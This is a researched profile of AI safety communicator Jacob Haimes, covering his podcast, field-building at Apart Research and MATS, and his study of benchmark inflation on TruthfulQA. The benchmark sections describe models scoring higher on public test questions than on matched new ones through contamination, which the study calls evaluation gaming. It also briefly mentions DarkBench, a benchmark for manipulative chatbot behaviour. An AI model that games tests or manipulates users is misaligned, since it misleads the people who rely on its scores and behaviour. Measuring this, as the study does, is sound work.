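# Jacob Haimes: the Into AI Safety podcast, benchmark research and criticism of AI claims

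## How Haimes entered AI safety, and his argument about the shortage of mentors

Jacob Haimes is an American engineer and science communicator who works in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He came to the field in 2023 from a job in healthcare IT, without a doctorate, and documented the obstacles as he met them in a podcast, Into AI Safety. He has since managed projects at Apart Research, a remote organisation that trains new researchers, where he has helped other newcomers past the same obstacles. He has also led a study of how far public test scores overstate what language models can do, and criticised the way companies and researchers describe AI.

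Field-building is the work of bringing people, training and money into a research field. In AI safety, much of it consists of research sprints and fellowships. A research sprint, or hackathon, is a short event, usually a weekend, in which small teams produce a first research result. A fellowship is a longer period of supported research with mentors. Participants hope to leave with a paper and someone senior who can vouch for them.

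### From mechanical engineering to Apart Research

Haimes studied at the University of Colorado Boulder, where he finished a bachelor's degree in mechanical engineering in May 2021 and a master's in computational modeling a year later. He specialised in optimisation methods and published two papers on soft robotics, the design of robots with flexible bodies. From May 2022 to January 2024, according to his February 2025 résumé, he was co-lead for information systems at Highlife Recovery, a healthcare company, and managed its move to electronic health records. He also co-founded ToobTek, which developed a 3D-printed device for practising intubation. Neither job involved machine-learning research.

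While still working full time in his healthcare job, Haimes joined an AI governance course at BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs introductory courses on AI risk, and did the readings for its technical course on his own. He took advice calls, messaged people on Discord and applied for every opening he could, without success. His classmates were more helpful, and through them he met a researcher willing to collaborate on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. He also wrote and revised a proposal to lead a project at AI Safety Camp, a programme of team research. A commenter on the forum post *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* described the camp as an attempt to train people without established mentors, and called the shortage of such mentors one of the large bottlenecks.

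Haimes says he took on three new roles in February 2024. He began leading discussion groups for BlueDot, where he had worked with more than 45 participants by early 2025. He joined the Odyssean Institute, for which he wrote grant applications and essays on AI, and he started at Apart Research. He calls himself Research Project Manager at Apart in his February 2025 résumé and in an undated list on his website, but Apart listed him as Research Assistant in a mid-2025 funding appeal and gave the project manager title to a colleague.

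### The argument of the 2023 post

Before he held any of those roles, Haimes tried to explain in *Documenting Journey Into AI Safety* (2023) why people in his position were giving up. He had seen two ways into the field: studying independently and applying for jobs, or doing a PhD first. He decided against the PhD after talking to people whose consensus was that it is worthwhile for someone who already knows which problem to study, which he did not. The field was also small and growing, so early work might shape later work, and very capable AI might arrive soon enough that the field needed people immediately.

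The same people told him that courses help less than contributing to research. Most of the openings he found required about five years of relevant work, or a master's degree with a PhD preferred. Those open to beginners were extremely competitive, and many required a move to Washington, the San Francisco Bay Area or London. Haimes concluded that the slogan about needing more people meant "more sufficiently experienced and credentialed people". Newcomers hear that they should skip the PhD, then find few openings at their level of experience.

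Apart from a fairly stable salary for three to five years, he said, a PhD provides experience of doing research under someone who knows far more. That kind of mentoring can also happen outside universities, but its supply depends on how many experienced people have time to spare. In a fast-growing field, the experts cannot mentor every newcomer, keep up their own research and still have a life outside it.

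To address the shortage of mentors, Haimes proposed recording his meetings with mentors and peers, with their permission, and publishing the important parts. He conceded that this would be worse than having one's own mentor, but a single conversation could reach many people. When the podcast began that October, Haimes (2023) described it in *Into AI Safety Podcast* as a "mentorship proxy" for others making the same move.

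He also raised the objection against himself that someone without mentors might be using a public project to secure the best ones. He replied that he had a stable part-time job and expected to find good mentors eventually. He promised to mentor others once he had the skills, and he asked readers to disregard the series when deciding whether to mentor him. His later teaching at BlueDot and work at Apart partly fulfil that promise. The request is harder to honour, because interviewing researchers for a podcast introduces the host to them even if nobody intends it to help him find mentors.

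The argument is weakest where it moves from mentoring to recordings of mentoring. A listener gets only a supervisor's advice, much of which is general enough to reuse. A supervisor also watches one person work, corrects the work, and later tells an employer whether that person is any good. Those other roles seem to matter a great deal. At the end of 2025, MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley and London, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that employers trust having worked with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague they know, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Haimes's own advice supports this. When a reader of the post asked for guidance, he recommended taking a BlueDot course with a group, largely for the connections.

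### From sprint to publication at Apart

Apart addresses the same shortage by reducing the expert time each newcomer needs. Newcomers start with a weekend sprint, open to anyone, and the report each team submits at the end is also its application for the next stage, the Studio. According to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, staff invite the best 5 to 20% of projects to the Studio, where teams spend several weeks polishing the write-up and drafting a proposal for further research. Teams can book feedback sessions with Apart's staff, and they fill in a short progress form each week. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship, so roughly 2 to 8% of sprint projects reach it.

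The fellowship lasts three to six months and requires at least ten hours a week. Each team develops its own idea and aims to produce a peer-reviewed paper with the participants as lead authors. Apart provides computing and conference travel but by default no stipend. The format therefore suits people who already have an income. 74% of participants are working professionals, and the median participant has 4.3 years of experience.

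Research project managers give most of the support in Apart Research's fellowship, with what the organisation calls "low-touch expert involvement", to avoid "mentor bottlenecks". By his own account, Haimes does this work, managing projects for teams in different places, revising the fellowship's curriculum and tools, and helping researchers communicate their results. He counts six workshop acceptances from these projects in 2024. He was doing this work within months of writing that experts could not mentor everyone, though his post had proposed recordings, rather than managers, as the answer.

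By November 2025 Apart Research counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 sprints, 485 submitted reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed publications. One of the papers, on DarkBench, a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, was selected for an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR, as only a small share of accepted papers are. Apart also claimed 30 placements at more than 20 organisations. That is few compared with 5,000 participants, although Apart admits that it tracked participants at its local sites poorly and expects more of them to change careers. The figures come from a fundraising appeal and have no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the 30 would have found such jobs anyway. Some alumni are sure that Apart helped them, including Luke Marks, who estimated that it advanced his career by one and a half to two years.

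A lack of money has limited this model more visibly than a lack of expertise. In mid-2025 Apart sought $954,800 for the next twelve months, including $691,200 for eight full-time staff. It had raised about $680,000 the previous year, and its funding was due to run out that June. In *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a donor asked how an established organisation had reached this point. Apart replied that the Long-Term Future Fund, itself short of money, had turned down a grant Apart had confidently expected, that Open Philanthropy had given less than hoped, and that funders had been slow to answer. Apart survived, but by November it had about four full-time staff and said it could not support all its qualified applicants. It estimated that supporting one fellow would cost about $5,000 and that another research project manager would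 cost about $90,000.

The format has since begun to change. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive, describes a 2026 fellowship that runs full time and in person for six to eight weeks, with experts mentoring remotely. This gives fellows more concentrated support but is harder to combine with a job, which Haimes had to do in 2023.

### Applicants, places and mentors since 2025

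MATS publishes unusually detailed figures on its applicants and mentors, and they show that newcomers now face far worse odds of acceptance than in 2022. Its first open round, in summer 2022, accepted 33% of applicants and every mentor who applied. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage, according to its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) and the discussion below it. For the following summer, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* gives about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers.

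MATS has had more willing mentors than it used, so a lack of volunteers does not explain those odds. It took only 27% of the mentors who applied for winter 2026. In summer 2025 it had 115 prospective mentors and used 57 of them for 98 fellows. A year later it had 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Kidd reported that applications from mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from fellows 1.8-fold. MATS may judge many of the prospective mentors unsuitable, which would leave good mentors scarce. Places are also expensive, because MATS offers each fellow a stipend of $19,200, $24,000 of computing and free housing.

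Each fellow also takes up little expert time. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. Its research managers also meet most fellows weekly and help with strategy and coordination. One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has worked with about 60 fellows. Haimes was right that the available mentoring would have to cover more people, and programmes have done this mainly by adding managers.

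The shortage he described is clearer when people look for jobs. The organisations that MATS interviewed said that a senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before quality drops, so even organisations with money hire people who need little supervision. Kidd likewise said in January 2026, in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that employers have funds and vacancies but ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management. MATS chose whom to interview, calls the result a synthesis of impressions and, as a mentoring programme, has an interest in finding mentors scarce. Job advertisements support its account, however. Of 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations in June 2026, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) classed 6% as accessible early in a career and 46% as explicitly senior. The count leaves out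 large AI companies and unadvertised jobs, but it matches what Haimes found in 2023. People who get into a selective fellowship fare much better, since 75% of MATS's pre-2026 alumni now work in the field.

Kidd himself thinks the main constraint is a lack of training programmes and of people to found organisations. The number of researchers that MATS places was growing only 1.25-fold a year, far more slowly than the number applying, and new organisations would create both posts and supervisors. MATS has acted on this view by adding a founding and field-building track in autumn 2026. Another possible constraint is the scarcity of research managers, which 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls a substantial bottleneck. It adds that a good manager need not be a great researcher. People drawn to AI safety usually want to do research themselves, which keeps the supply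 of managers low. If this is right, the field is at least as short of research managers like Haimes as it is of experts.

Other critics doubt that the field should try to bring in more people at all. One commenter on Kidd's post argued that the typical MATS participant had become worse, and that half of a cohort could not explain at the end why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected that figure and pointed to rising mentor ratings, placements and coding scores. The commenter answered that the ratings rose because mentors now look mostly for machine-learning skill. Kidd largely accepted this description but thought the change was good, so the two disagree about what makes an entrant useful. More mentoring also does not help safety if it leads people to work against it. Another contributor to the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, who once helped recruit people at workshops,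 recalled that the clearest effect on any participant was that they went to OpenAI to make its models more capable.

Demand for beginners may also shrink. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, because AI tools do more of that work and experienced engineers benefit more from using them. They expected to value research judgement and the ability to direct AI systems instead, which are harder to learn from a weekend project or a recorded conversation.

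The evidence suggests that the bottleneck has moved more than it has eased. Experts willing to take part in a mentoring programme are easier to find than they were, but paid posts with supervision are scarce, and so are the managers and money to run programmes. Nobody has measured how many of the roughly 2,000 people MATS turned away in 2026 could have done useful research with a mentor, and the strength of Haimes's original claim depends on that number.

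Haimes has kept returning to the question. He interviewed Kidd for Into AI Safety, and the notes to the episode, *Scaling AI Safety Through Mentorship w/ Dr. Ryan Kidd*, describe "amplifiers", people who help others do research, as an opportunity that most of the field misses. Commenting under Kidd's post as the founder of the podcast network Kairos.fm, Haimes emphasized that little infrastructure exists to support people who make their own opportunities, and that doing so takes more financial stability than many of them have. In 2023 he had mentioned his own stable job only to show that he was not competing with anyone for a mentor.

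## The Into AI Safety podcast: from audio diary to interviews

Haimes planned the podcast as a record of his own progress, but most of its episodes are interviews with other people. In his 2023 post, he proposed to begin with his path so far and then keep an audio journal of two projects, his research plan for AI Safety Camp and his work on mechanistic interpretability. He also intended to record his meetings with people from his courses, which he was having several times a week. He planned to report on the courses he took, how his views changed and his applications to programmes such as MATS.

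### The diary, October 2023 to March 2024

The first episode came out in late October 2023. In *MINISODE: Introduction and Motivation*, Haimes explained why he was starting the podcast and how he had come to it. His first guest was Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, who discussed Haimes's proposal to lead a project there. Haimes had doubted that he was qualified, but went ahead after checking with Linda Linsefors, who had posted the call for project leads. He found that he learned a lot just from revising the proposal. A newcomer could conclude that asking the organisers is better than ruling yourself out, and that drafting a proposal is useful practice even if the application fails.

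In December he interviewed Alice Rigg about applications, and in January 2024 he covered a hackathon and ways of staying up to date in AI. Hackathons give newcomers a quick way to contribute to research, which he had been hearing they should do. For people who want to make their own podcast, Haimes described how he had set his up and pointed to the recording tools OBS, Craig and Riverside. Under the original post, he gave a reader more general advice, saying that he had spent a lot of time looking for openings but had got much further by creating projects himself.

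Some of these episodes, including the conversation with Ellen, are close to the recorded mentoring he had promised. In another, Esben Kran, a founder of Apart Research, reviews Haimes's application for funding. Listeners hear what an experienced person would change in a real application, which is hard to learn from general advice. Haimes benefited too, and he started work at Apart in February 2024. Nothing suggests that the recording got him the job, but this is the kind of overlap he had worried about in 2023.

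By early March 2024 Haimes had released 15 episodes, the latest being the first part of an interview with Peter Park. He then released a short episode on restructuring the podcast, where he announced that he would remove some older episodes from the feed. He left them in after getting some advice, according to a note that Into AI Safety later added to the episode. All 19 episodes since then have been interviews.

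Into AI Safety's *All Episodes* page listed 35 episodes in November 2026. On average, the first 15 came out about nine days apart and the next 20 about seven weeks apart. Four episodes have come out since the one on 1 June 2026. In these, Ethan Roland talked about making models safer during pretraining, Evan Miyazono about gaps in civilisation's resilience, Allan Brooks and Etienne Brisson about psychological harm from AI, and Alex Obadia about coordination between AI agents.

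The podcast was originally for people changing careers, but according to its current description, it is meant to help people of any background take part in the debate about how to regulate AI. Haimes therefore records asides some weeks after each interview to define terms, check figures or clarify a disagreement, and a bell marks each point for which he has added a link. Chase Precopia has edited the audio since episode 3 and wrote the music.

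Haimes publishes the show through his network, Kairos.fm, which is distinct from the AI safety field-building organisation Kairos. The network also carries muckrAIkers and, since 2026, a series on universal basic income hosted by Joe Williams, a freelance translator who lost his livelihood to AI in 2025. Listeners can pay $2 a month for longer versions of the interviews. Haimes describes the subscription as part of an effort to make podcasting sustainable.

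### Interviews about building the field

Three of the interviews are with people who have helped build AI safety organisations. Park, then a postdoctoral fellow working with the physicist Max Tegmark at MIT, had co-founded StakeOut.AI, a non-profit that aimed to make AI go well for humans and had recently dissolved for lack of money. Haimes presented the three-episode interview with Park as an account of the struggles and accomplishments of the period just after AI became a mainstream subject. In an aside, Haimes tried to work out the cost of training a leading model. He later told a listener that the companies' own figures were almost useless for this because they were loose and included salaries.

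Li-Lian Ang, BlueDot Impact's first hire and now its product manager, appeared in September 2025 on Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (2025). By then BlueDot had organised its teaching around three threats: weaker human oversight in high-risk settings such as warfare, catastrophic terrorism, and the concentration of wealth and power. She and Haimes also discussed what BlueDot does about elitism and echo chambers in AI safety. Haimes calls Ang a good friend and says he enjoyed his contract work for BlueDot, so listeners can take those ties into account. He also recommends applying for BlueDot's vacancies and asks applicants to mention the podcast, which makes the episode partly a recommendation of a former employer.

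Ryan Kidd of MATS appeared on the podcast in February 2026. Haimes says he pushed Kidd especially on how MATS keeps its research independent of its funders' priorities and how it selects mentors and participants. The episode notes link to reports about the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its collapse in 2022 ended a large source of money for AI safety, and its bankruptcy team later investigated $6.5 million in payments to one AI safety group.

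### Will Petillo and the case for a pause

In June 2025, Haimes released *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, an interview with the onboarding lead at PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants to halt development of the most advanced models. Petillo had joined its online discussions to argue, because he feared that protests would backfire, and stayed when he found more thought behind them than he had assumed.

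Petillo's main argument is that AI is easiest to control at the training stage, because governments have far fewer parties to deal with then than they would later. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and they depend on a few hardware suppliers. Each new model has several new abilities, each ability leads to several technologies, and each of those affects society in ways nobody can foresee. He wants an international treaty rather than a pause by one country alone. He also argues that even a five-minute pause would be worth having if governments enforced it, because they would first have had to talk to each other, find ways to monitor compliance and respond to public pressure.

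Haimes agreed with the last point but questioned how much a pause would achieve. He said that social media algorithms already do harm and that a halt to frontier training would not affect them. Nor would it stop improvements to the targeting systems Israel has used in Gaza, he argued, because they are not based on language models. He said in the conversation that a pause would have no meaningful effect on military AI, but in an aside recorded three weeks later he granted that armed forces were starting to experiment with language models and that a pause would probably slow them down. Petillo answered that regulating existing uses means deciding which are acceptable, and that a movement that tried to do so would lose the single demand that unites it.

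They also disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of very large models. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Haimes thought the bill had no means of enforcement. Petillo asked why, then, companies had fought it so hard. Haimes replied that they oppose any rule that could lead to more rules, and Petillo said that was exactly why he supported the bill. Haimes's objection seems too strong, since he himself later summarized the bill as allowing lawsuits against developers if a model caused deaths or millions of dollars in damage.

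In another aside, Haimes returned to the obstacles newcomers face. In 2023 he had blamed a lack of mentors and entry-level positions. Now he also blamed the culture, particularly that of the online forum LessWrong and the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. He said their members expect newcomers to have read very long texts that use unfamiliar terms for familiar ideas, and stop listening to people who slip up. He claimed that almost everyone who wants to enter AI safety is made to feel they must change to be of value. He gave no evidence of how common this is, though Petillo had also met new members, such as schoolteachers, who hesitated to speak because they were not experts.

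### David Thorstad against the singularity hypothesis

In November 2025 Haimes published *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview with a Vanderbilt philosopher he had met when Thorstad gave a talk at Apart. Thorstad rejects one of the best-known arguments for worrying about AI, the singularity hypothesis. This is the idea that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far exceeds human intelligence. Haimes explains it with the example of a system that needs two months to design a better version of itself, which needs only one month to design the next. If every round took half as long as the one before, the rounds would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … months, and infinitely many of them would fit into four months.

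Thorstad considers the hypothesis so ambitious because of the acceleration it predicts. Suppose an AI's capability, A, grows at a rate proportional to Aᵖ. When p equals 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes the same time. When p is greater than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last and A becomes infinite after a finite time. Thorstad says defenders of the hypothesis usually meant this accelerating growth, continuing until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Some now defend a "weak" version without the acceleration or the enormous lead. He regards that as a different claim, which needs its own defence.

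He does not rely on the common objection that intelligence is too vague a concept, because a defender can replace the concept with a collection of test scores and make the same prediction. Haimes, who finds the concept of intelligence very problematic, said this helped him and set the problem aside.

Thorstad gives most of his reasons for doubting the acceleration in his paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and few of them in the episode. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. A process can move only as fast as its slowest step, such as building hardware. Physics also limits how far hardware can improve. Exponential growth in computing power has often brought only roughly linear gains in performance, for instance at chess. All of these lower p. He adds that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its defenders have offered.

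A defender can accept that ideas get harder to find and still expect acceleration. Unlike in most fields, a discovery in AI can produce more researchers, because a company can run many copies of a better model and set them to work on the next one. The research effort may therefore grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad acknowledged that the research group Epoch AI and people at Open Philanthropy have proposed models with different conclusions from his.

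The evidence for this reply is stronger now than when they spoke, because AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. Progress may still not be accelerating, since each advance may also be getting harder to make.

Thorstad's doubts about whether AI can speed up its own development look weaker than they did in 2025. Nobody has shown that any speed-up will last long enough to produce a singularity as he defines it. But a shorter speed-up could leave governments and companies very little time to react, so the weak version he dismisses deserves more attention than he gave it.

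Thorstad thinks other arguments also rely on the singularity hypothesis. Some people who care mainly about the distant future believe we are in a "time of perils", when the risk of human extinction is high but will soon fall almost to zero. Their argument depends on that fall, because if the risk stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries, and there would be much less future to protect. When Thorstad asks why the risk should fall, people often tell him that very intelligent AI will remove it, which again assumes a singularity.

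Haimes was often harsher than his guest. He compared such arguments to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. Thorstad explained that, by this reasoning, a one in 10²⁰ chance of bringing about 10⁴⁰ lives is worth 10²⁰ lives on average, which outweighs anything else one could do. But he was not sure he wanted to press the objection, because it is very hard to find a theory of rational choice that avoids this result without creating others just as strange. Thorstad praised the effective altruism movement for being unusually willing to hear from critics, and mentioned that it had paid for some of his work. Haimes objected that the movement had become an echo chamber. Thorstad answered that any group finds this hard to avoid, especially when its members read the same forums and live in the same houses.

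Haimes asked whether the disappointment over GPT-5, released that August, meant that an AI bubble was about to burst. Thorstad declined to predict, saying that sceptics too had embarrassed themselves by declaring that AI would never do something it did six months later. His caution has proved more justified than the mood Haimes described.

Haimes checked Thorstad's claim that effective altruists and similar donors moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from causes such as global health to AI safety. He estimated total AI safety funding in 2024 at about $180 million. Open Philanthropy gave $136 million of that, and about twice as much to global health and wellbeing. Private investment in AI that year was about $150 billion, more than 800 times the safety total, and Haimes used the comparison to show how small the safety budget is beside the industry's. His estimate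 also suggests that Thorstad's figure was too high, at least for that year, though Haimes did not point this out. He said that he too was paid to some extent from this kind of funding.

### Whom Haimes invites

Haimes's choice of guests suggests that he sees AI safety as a broad subject that involves more than just researchers. Since 2024 he has interviewed a compliance officer, a campaigner for a pause, a policy analyst working on international red lines and a founder who had lost three technology jobs. Brisson and Brooks, the founder and programme director of The Human Line Project, discussed psychological harm that AI has already caused. Thorstad complained that funders had narrowed the term "AI safety" to the risk of extinction, and Haimes agreed.

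Many of them also come from his own circle. Ang is a friend, Ellen put him in touch with Petillo, and Igor Krawczuk became his co-host on muckrAIkers. Zainab Majid, whom he interviewed in May 2026, co-founded Asymmetric Security, which investigates cyberattacks. Apart lists the company among its alumni's organisations, and the episode's chapter list shows about seven minutes on her history with Haimes. Such connections help a small podcast find guests and can make them more candid. They also mean that newcomers who use the podcast to learn about the field get a view based partly on the people Haimes knows.

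### The audience

The little available evidence suggests a small audience. The show has five ratings on Apple Podcasts, all five stars. The app Castbox showed four subscribers and 22 plays when the podcast had 28 episodes. These figures leave out downloads and plays on other services, including Spotify, so the real audience is larger.

Haimes's episode announcements drew modest attention on the forums where he posted them. His *Double Podcast Drop on AI Safety* (2025), which announced the Petillo interview, received five points and no comments on LessWrong. The diary posts on applications and the hackathon had received 12 and 11 points there, and the first Park interview six, so readers may have liked the practical episodes at least as much as the interviews. The first Park interview received 21 points on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one listener praised the bell that signals links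 and another, who had worked in industry, offered to help with the question of training costs.

Before the podcast had helped anyone, a newcomer who replied to the 2023 post called the names and resources in it "incredibly valuable pointers". No listener who commented on these announcements reported finding a mentor, project or job through the podcast.

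## The retro-holdout study: measuring how far public benchmarks overstate models

Haimes's study of overstated test scores grew out of a hackathon on testing AI models that he joined in November 2023, a month after his podcast began. He and Cenny Wenner led the work with five other coauthors at Apart Research, and they released it in autumn 2024. The results cover models that companies have since replaced.

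A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions used to score and compare AI models. High scores bring publicity, so developers want them. But most benchmarks are public, and language models learn from text collected across the internet, so a model's training data may include the questions and answers. Researchers call this data contamination. It can let a model score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out.

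The usual safeguard is a holdout dataset, which is test data from the same source as the public data but kept hidden while models are developed. A model that has gained nothing from the public questions should do about equally well on both sets. Most benchmark makers publish all their data, leaving no holdout. Haimes's team tried to make one afterwards, which they called a retro-holdout.

### TruthfulQA and the hackathon

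The team chose TruthfulQA because it is relevant to safety and widely used. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Models trained to imitate human writing pick up such falsehoods because people often write them. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, which Haimes's team adapted.

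At the hackathon, Haimes, Philippon and colleagues wrote 24 new questions by hand to match TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category (*Detecting Implicit Gaming through Retrospective Evaluation Sets*, 2023). They also had GPT-4 generate a second set, which they cut to 72 questions. The newest GPT-4 scored 93% on both the public and generated questions, and 75% on the handwritten ones. The team thought 24 questions were too few to conclude anything from the 18-point gap, and tentatively found that GPT-4 had not gamed the benchmark.

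### Writing the new questions and testing them

The full study, *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. This time the team used no language models to write questions, so that a model's tendencies could not affect the comparison. They also left out the part of TruthfulQA that Lin and colleagues had filtered by removing questions GPT-3 reliably got right. Nobody could repeat that filtering because the same GPT-3 was no longer available. The new set, Retro-Misconceptions, matches the unfiltered questions in the Misconceptions category.

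The team recommends writing each new question by drawing an old one at random and matching its topic, sentence structure and number of answers without copying it. The new set should have the same patterns as the old one, such as frequent references to the United States, and contain similar mistakes. It should leave out anything that became known only after the benchmark's release. The team then revised the questions until the two sets were indistinguishable on all four statistical tests.

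The difficulty test uses models whose training data ended before TruthfulQA came out. They cannot have learned from it, so they should do equally well on both sets. Scores on the two sets differed by 1.3 percentage points (±2.8) for GPT-NeoX-20B, 1.2 (±7.4) for Babbage-002 and 3.3 (±8.0) for Davinci-002.

Another test compares the meanings of the questions. A program converts each question and its answers into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The team calculated how similar the questions within each set were to one another, then repeatedly mixed the two sets and split them at random to see how unusual the original values were. The p-values were 6.67% for the old set and 93.48% for the new one. Both sets passed narrowly, since Haimes and colleagues had set the passing range at 5% to 95% in an earlier workshop abstract.

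The team also trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, to label questions as old or new. It was right on 53.7% of the questions kept out of its training. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

In the human test, 23 people recruited online each studied ten labelled questions from each set, then tried ten times to pick the one new question out of three. They were right in about 72 of 230 trials (31.3%), while guessing would give about 77 (33.3%). Chance alone moves such a total by about seven either way, so the result doesn't suggest that they could see a difference.

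But failing to detect a difference does not prove that there is none. At the usual 5% threshold, the participants would have needed about 89 correct answers to show that they could tell the sets apart. If they recognised the new question in a tenth of the trials and guessed in the rest, they would be right 40% of the time on average, and the test would still miss the difference about one time in three. Revising the questions until they pass also makes a pass less informative, because each attempt is another opportunity to pass by luck.

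### How large the gaps were

The team gave 20 models both sets as multiple-choice questions. They changed the order of the options and repeated each question until one answer was clearly ahead. They then calculated each model's benchmark inflation:

benchmark inflation = score on the public benchmark − score on the retro-holdout

A model that scores 80% on the public questions and 70% on the new ones has a public score inflated by 10 percentage points. The largest inflation was about 16 points. GPT-3.5's was 13.1 points, GPT-4's was 11.1, and that of Mistral 7B, a small model with downloadable weights, was 8.5.

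The decimals make these figures look more precise than they are. The Misconceptions category has only 100 questions, and the study used part of it. Even with 100 questions in each set, a single model would need a gap of roughly 10 to 14 points, depending on its score, to make chance an unlikely explanation. The 16-point gap is also the largest of 20 uncertain estimates, and the largest is usually too high. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they all answered the same new questions. If those happened to be hard, every model's score would fall.

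### Whether exposure explains the gaps

Benchmark inflation measures the effect of exposure only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones for the model being tested. The main evidence that they are is the difficulty test, which relies on three weak models. Haimes and colleagues illustrate the problem with a primary school pupil who takes two maths tests, one of which includes university material. The pupil may score the same on both because they can't answer anything above a certain level. The team tried to address this by giving the weak models example questions, a better prompt and permission to choose several answers, which helps but doesn't make them as capable as GPT-4.

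In the hackathon, the team adjusted the generated questions so that Davinci-002 scored 36% on both the generated and the public sets. GPT-3.5 then scored 88% on the generated set and 64% on the public one, so equal scores from Davinci-002 clearly did not guarantee equal difficulty for a stronger model. The problem is probably smaller for the handwritten set, because questions written by GPT-4 may be unusually easy for a related model.

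The new questions could plausibly be harder. Lin and colleagues chose first from the well-known misconceptions, so anyone writing new questions later has to use others, which may be more obscure. A strong model could have learned the famous ones from ordinary training text. About 60% of the benchmark's sources are Wikipedia pages, by a commenter's count under the forum post *Gaming TruthfulQA*. A weak model would do badly on both sets, so its scores would not show the difference in difficulty. If the new questions were five or six points harder for GPT-4, that would explain half of its gap. The study had people sort the questions, but having them answer the questions would have tested difficulty more directly.

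The training dates may also make simple contamination a less obvious explanation for GPT-4's 11.1 points. OpenAI's *davinci-002* and *babbage-002* pages give both models a knowledge cutoff of 1 September 2021. TruthfulQA came out on 8 September, so both qualify by a week. But an archived copy of OpenAI's *Models* page from February 2024 also gives September 2021 as the end of the training data for the standard GPT-4. If the team tested that version, at most three weeks of its main training data came from after TruthfulQA's release. OpenAI could still have exposed the model to the questions when refining it later.

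Earlier researchers had tested for memorisation by hiding a wrong answer in each TruthfulQA question and asking models to reproduce it. Mistral 7B did so word for word 15% of the time, GPT-4 12% and GPT-3.5 10%, so these models had probably seen the benchmark. Yet Mistral 7B's score was the least inflated of the three. Haimes and colleagues noted this but said that three models are too few to reveal a pattern.

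They nevertheless concluded that without meaningful oversight "model developers *will* game evaluations". The study shows at most that public exposure raised some scores, and it contains no evidence about what developers intended or will do. It defines evaluation gaming as any process that makes benchmark scores exceed practical usefulness, which includes accidents, whereas most readers take gaming to mean cheating. The hackathon report had separated unintentional from intentional gaming, but the later measurements do not distinguish between the two.

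The team acknowledged that the study covered one dataset, so the method may not work on others, and that a retro-holdout copies the biases of the original. They argued that one clear case is enough to show that evaluation gaming happens, and said they had chosen to rule out other explanations in one case rather than cover many benchmarks. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on the difficulty test.

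### GSM1k and the question of the best models

A team at the data company Scale AI did a similar study at about the same time, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). The team had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k, although Haimes and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 13%. The Phi and Mistral families did consistently worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, showed little or no drop.

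GSM1k has better evidence that its new problems are as hard as the old ones. In 15 minutes, fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old set and 4.36 from the new one, so the new problems were if anything slightly easier. People trying to spot the one new problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. This test included more than five times as many attempts as the one in Haimes's study. Zhang and colleagues also compared the sets using GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they describe as trained only on data from before 2021, and found little difference.

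Haimes and colleagues ran their own tests on GSM1k and concluded that it was not similar enough to GSM8k. They compared the only 50 GSM1k problems that were public with 1,319 from GSM8k. The embedding test gave p-values of 3.02% and 98.7%, both outside the passing range, and the classifier did slightly better than chance. The published problems therefore differ detectably from the old ones, as Zhang and colleagues had warned. But 50 problems are about 4% of GSM1k, and a difference in wording does not make problems harder. The result is a fair objection to treating GSM1k as a perfect holdout, but it gives little reason to doubt the drops in score.

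The studies disagree about the best models, perhaps partly because they test different subjects. A model that can do arithmetic can solve a new problem even if it has memorised old ones. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation, partly because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. But learning the answer to a question about one misconception does not help a model answer a question about another. Memorisation would therefore inflate TruthfulQA scores more, though a new question set with more obscure facts would also widen the gap between the old and new scores.

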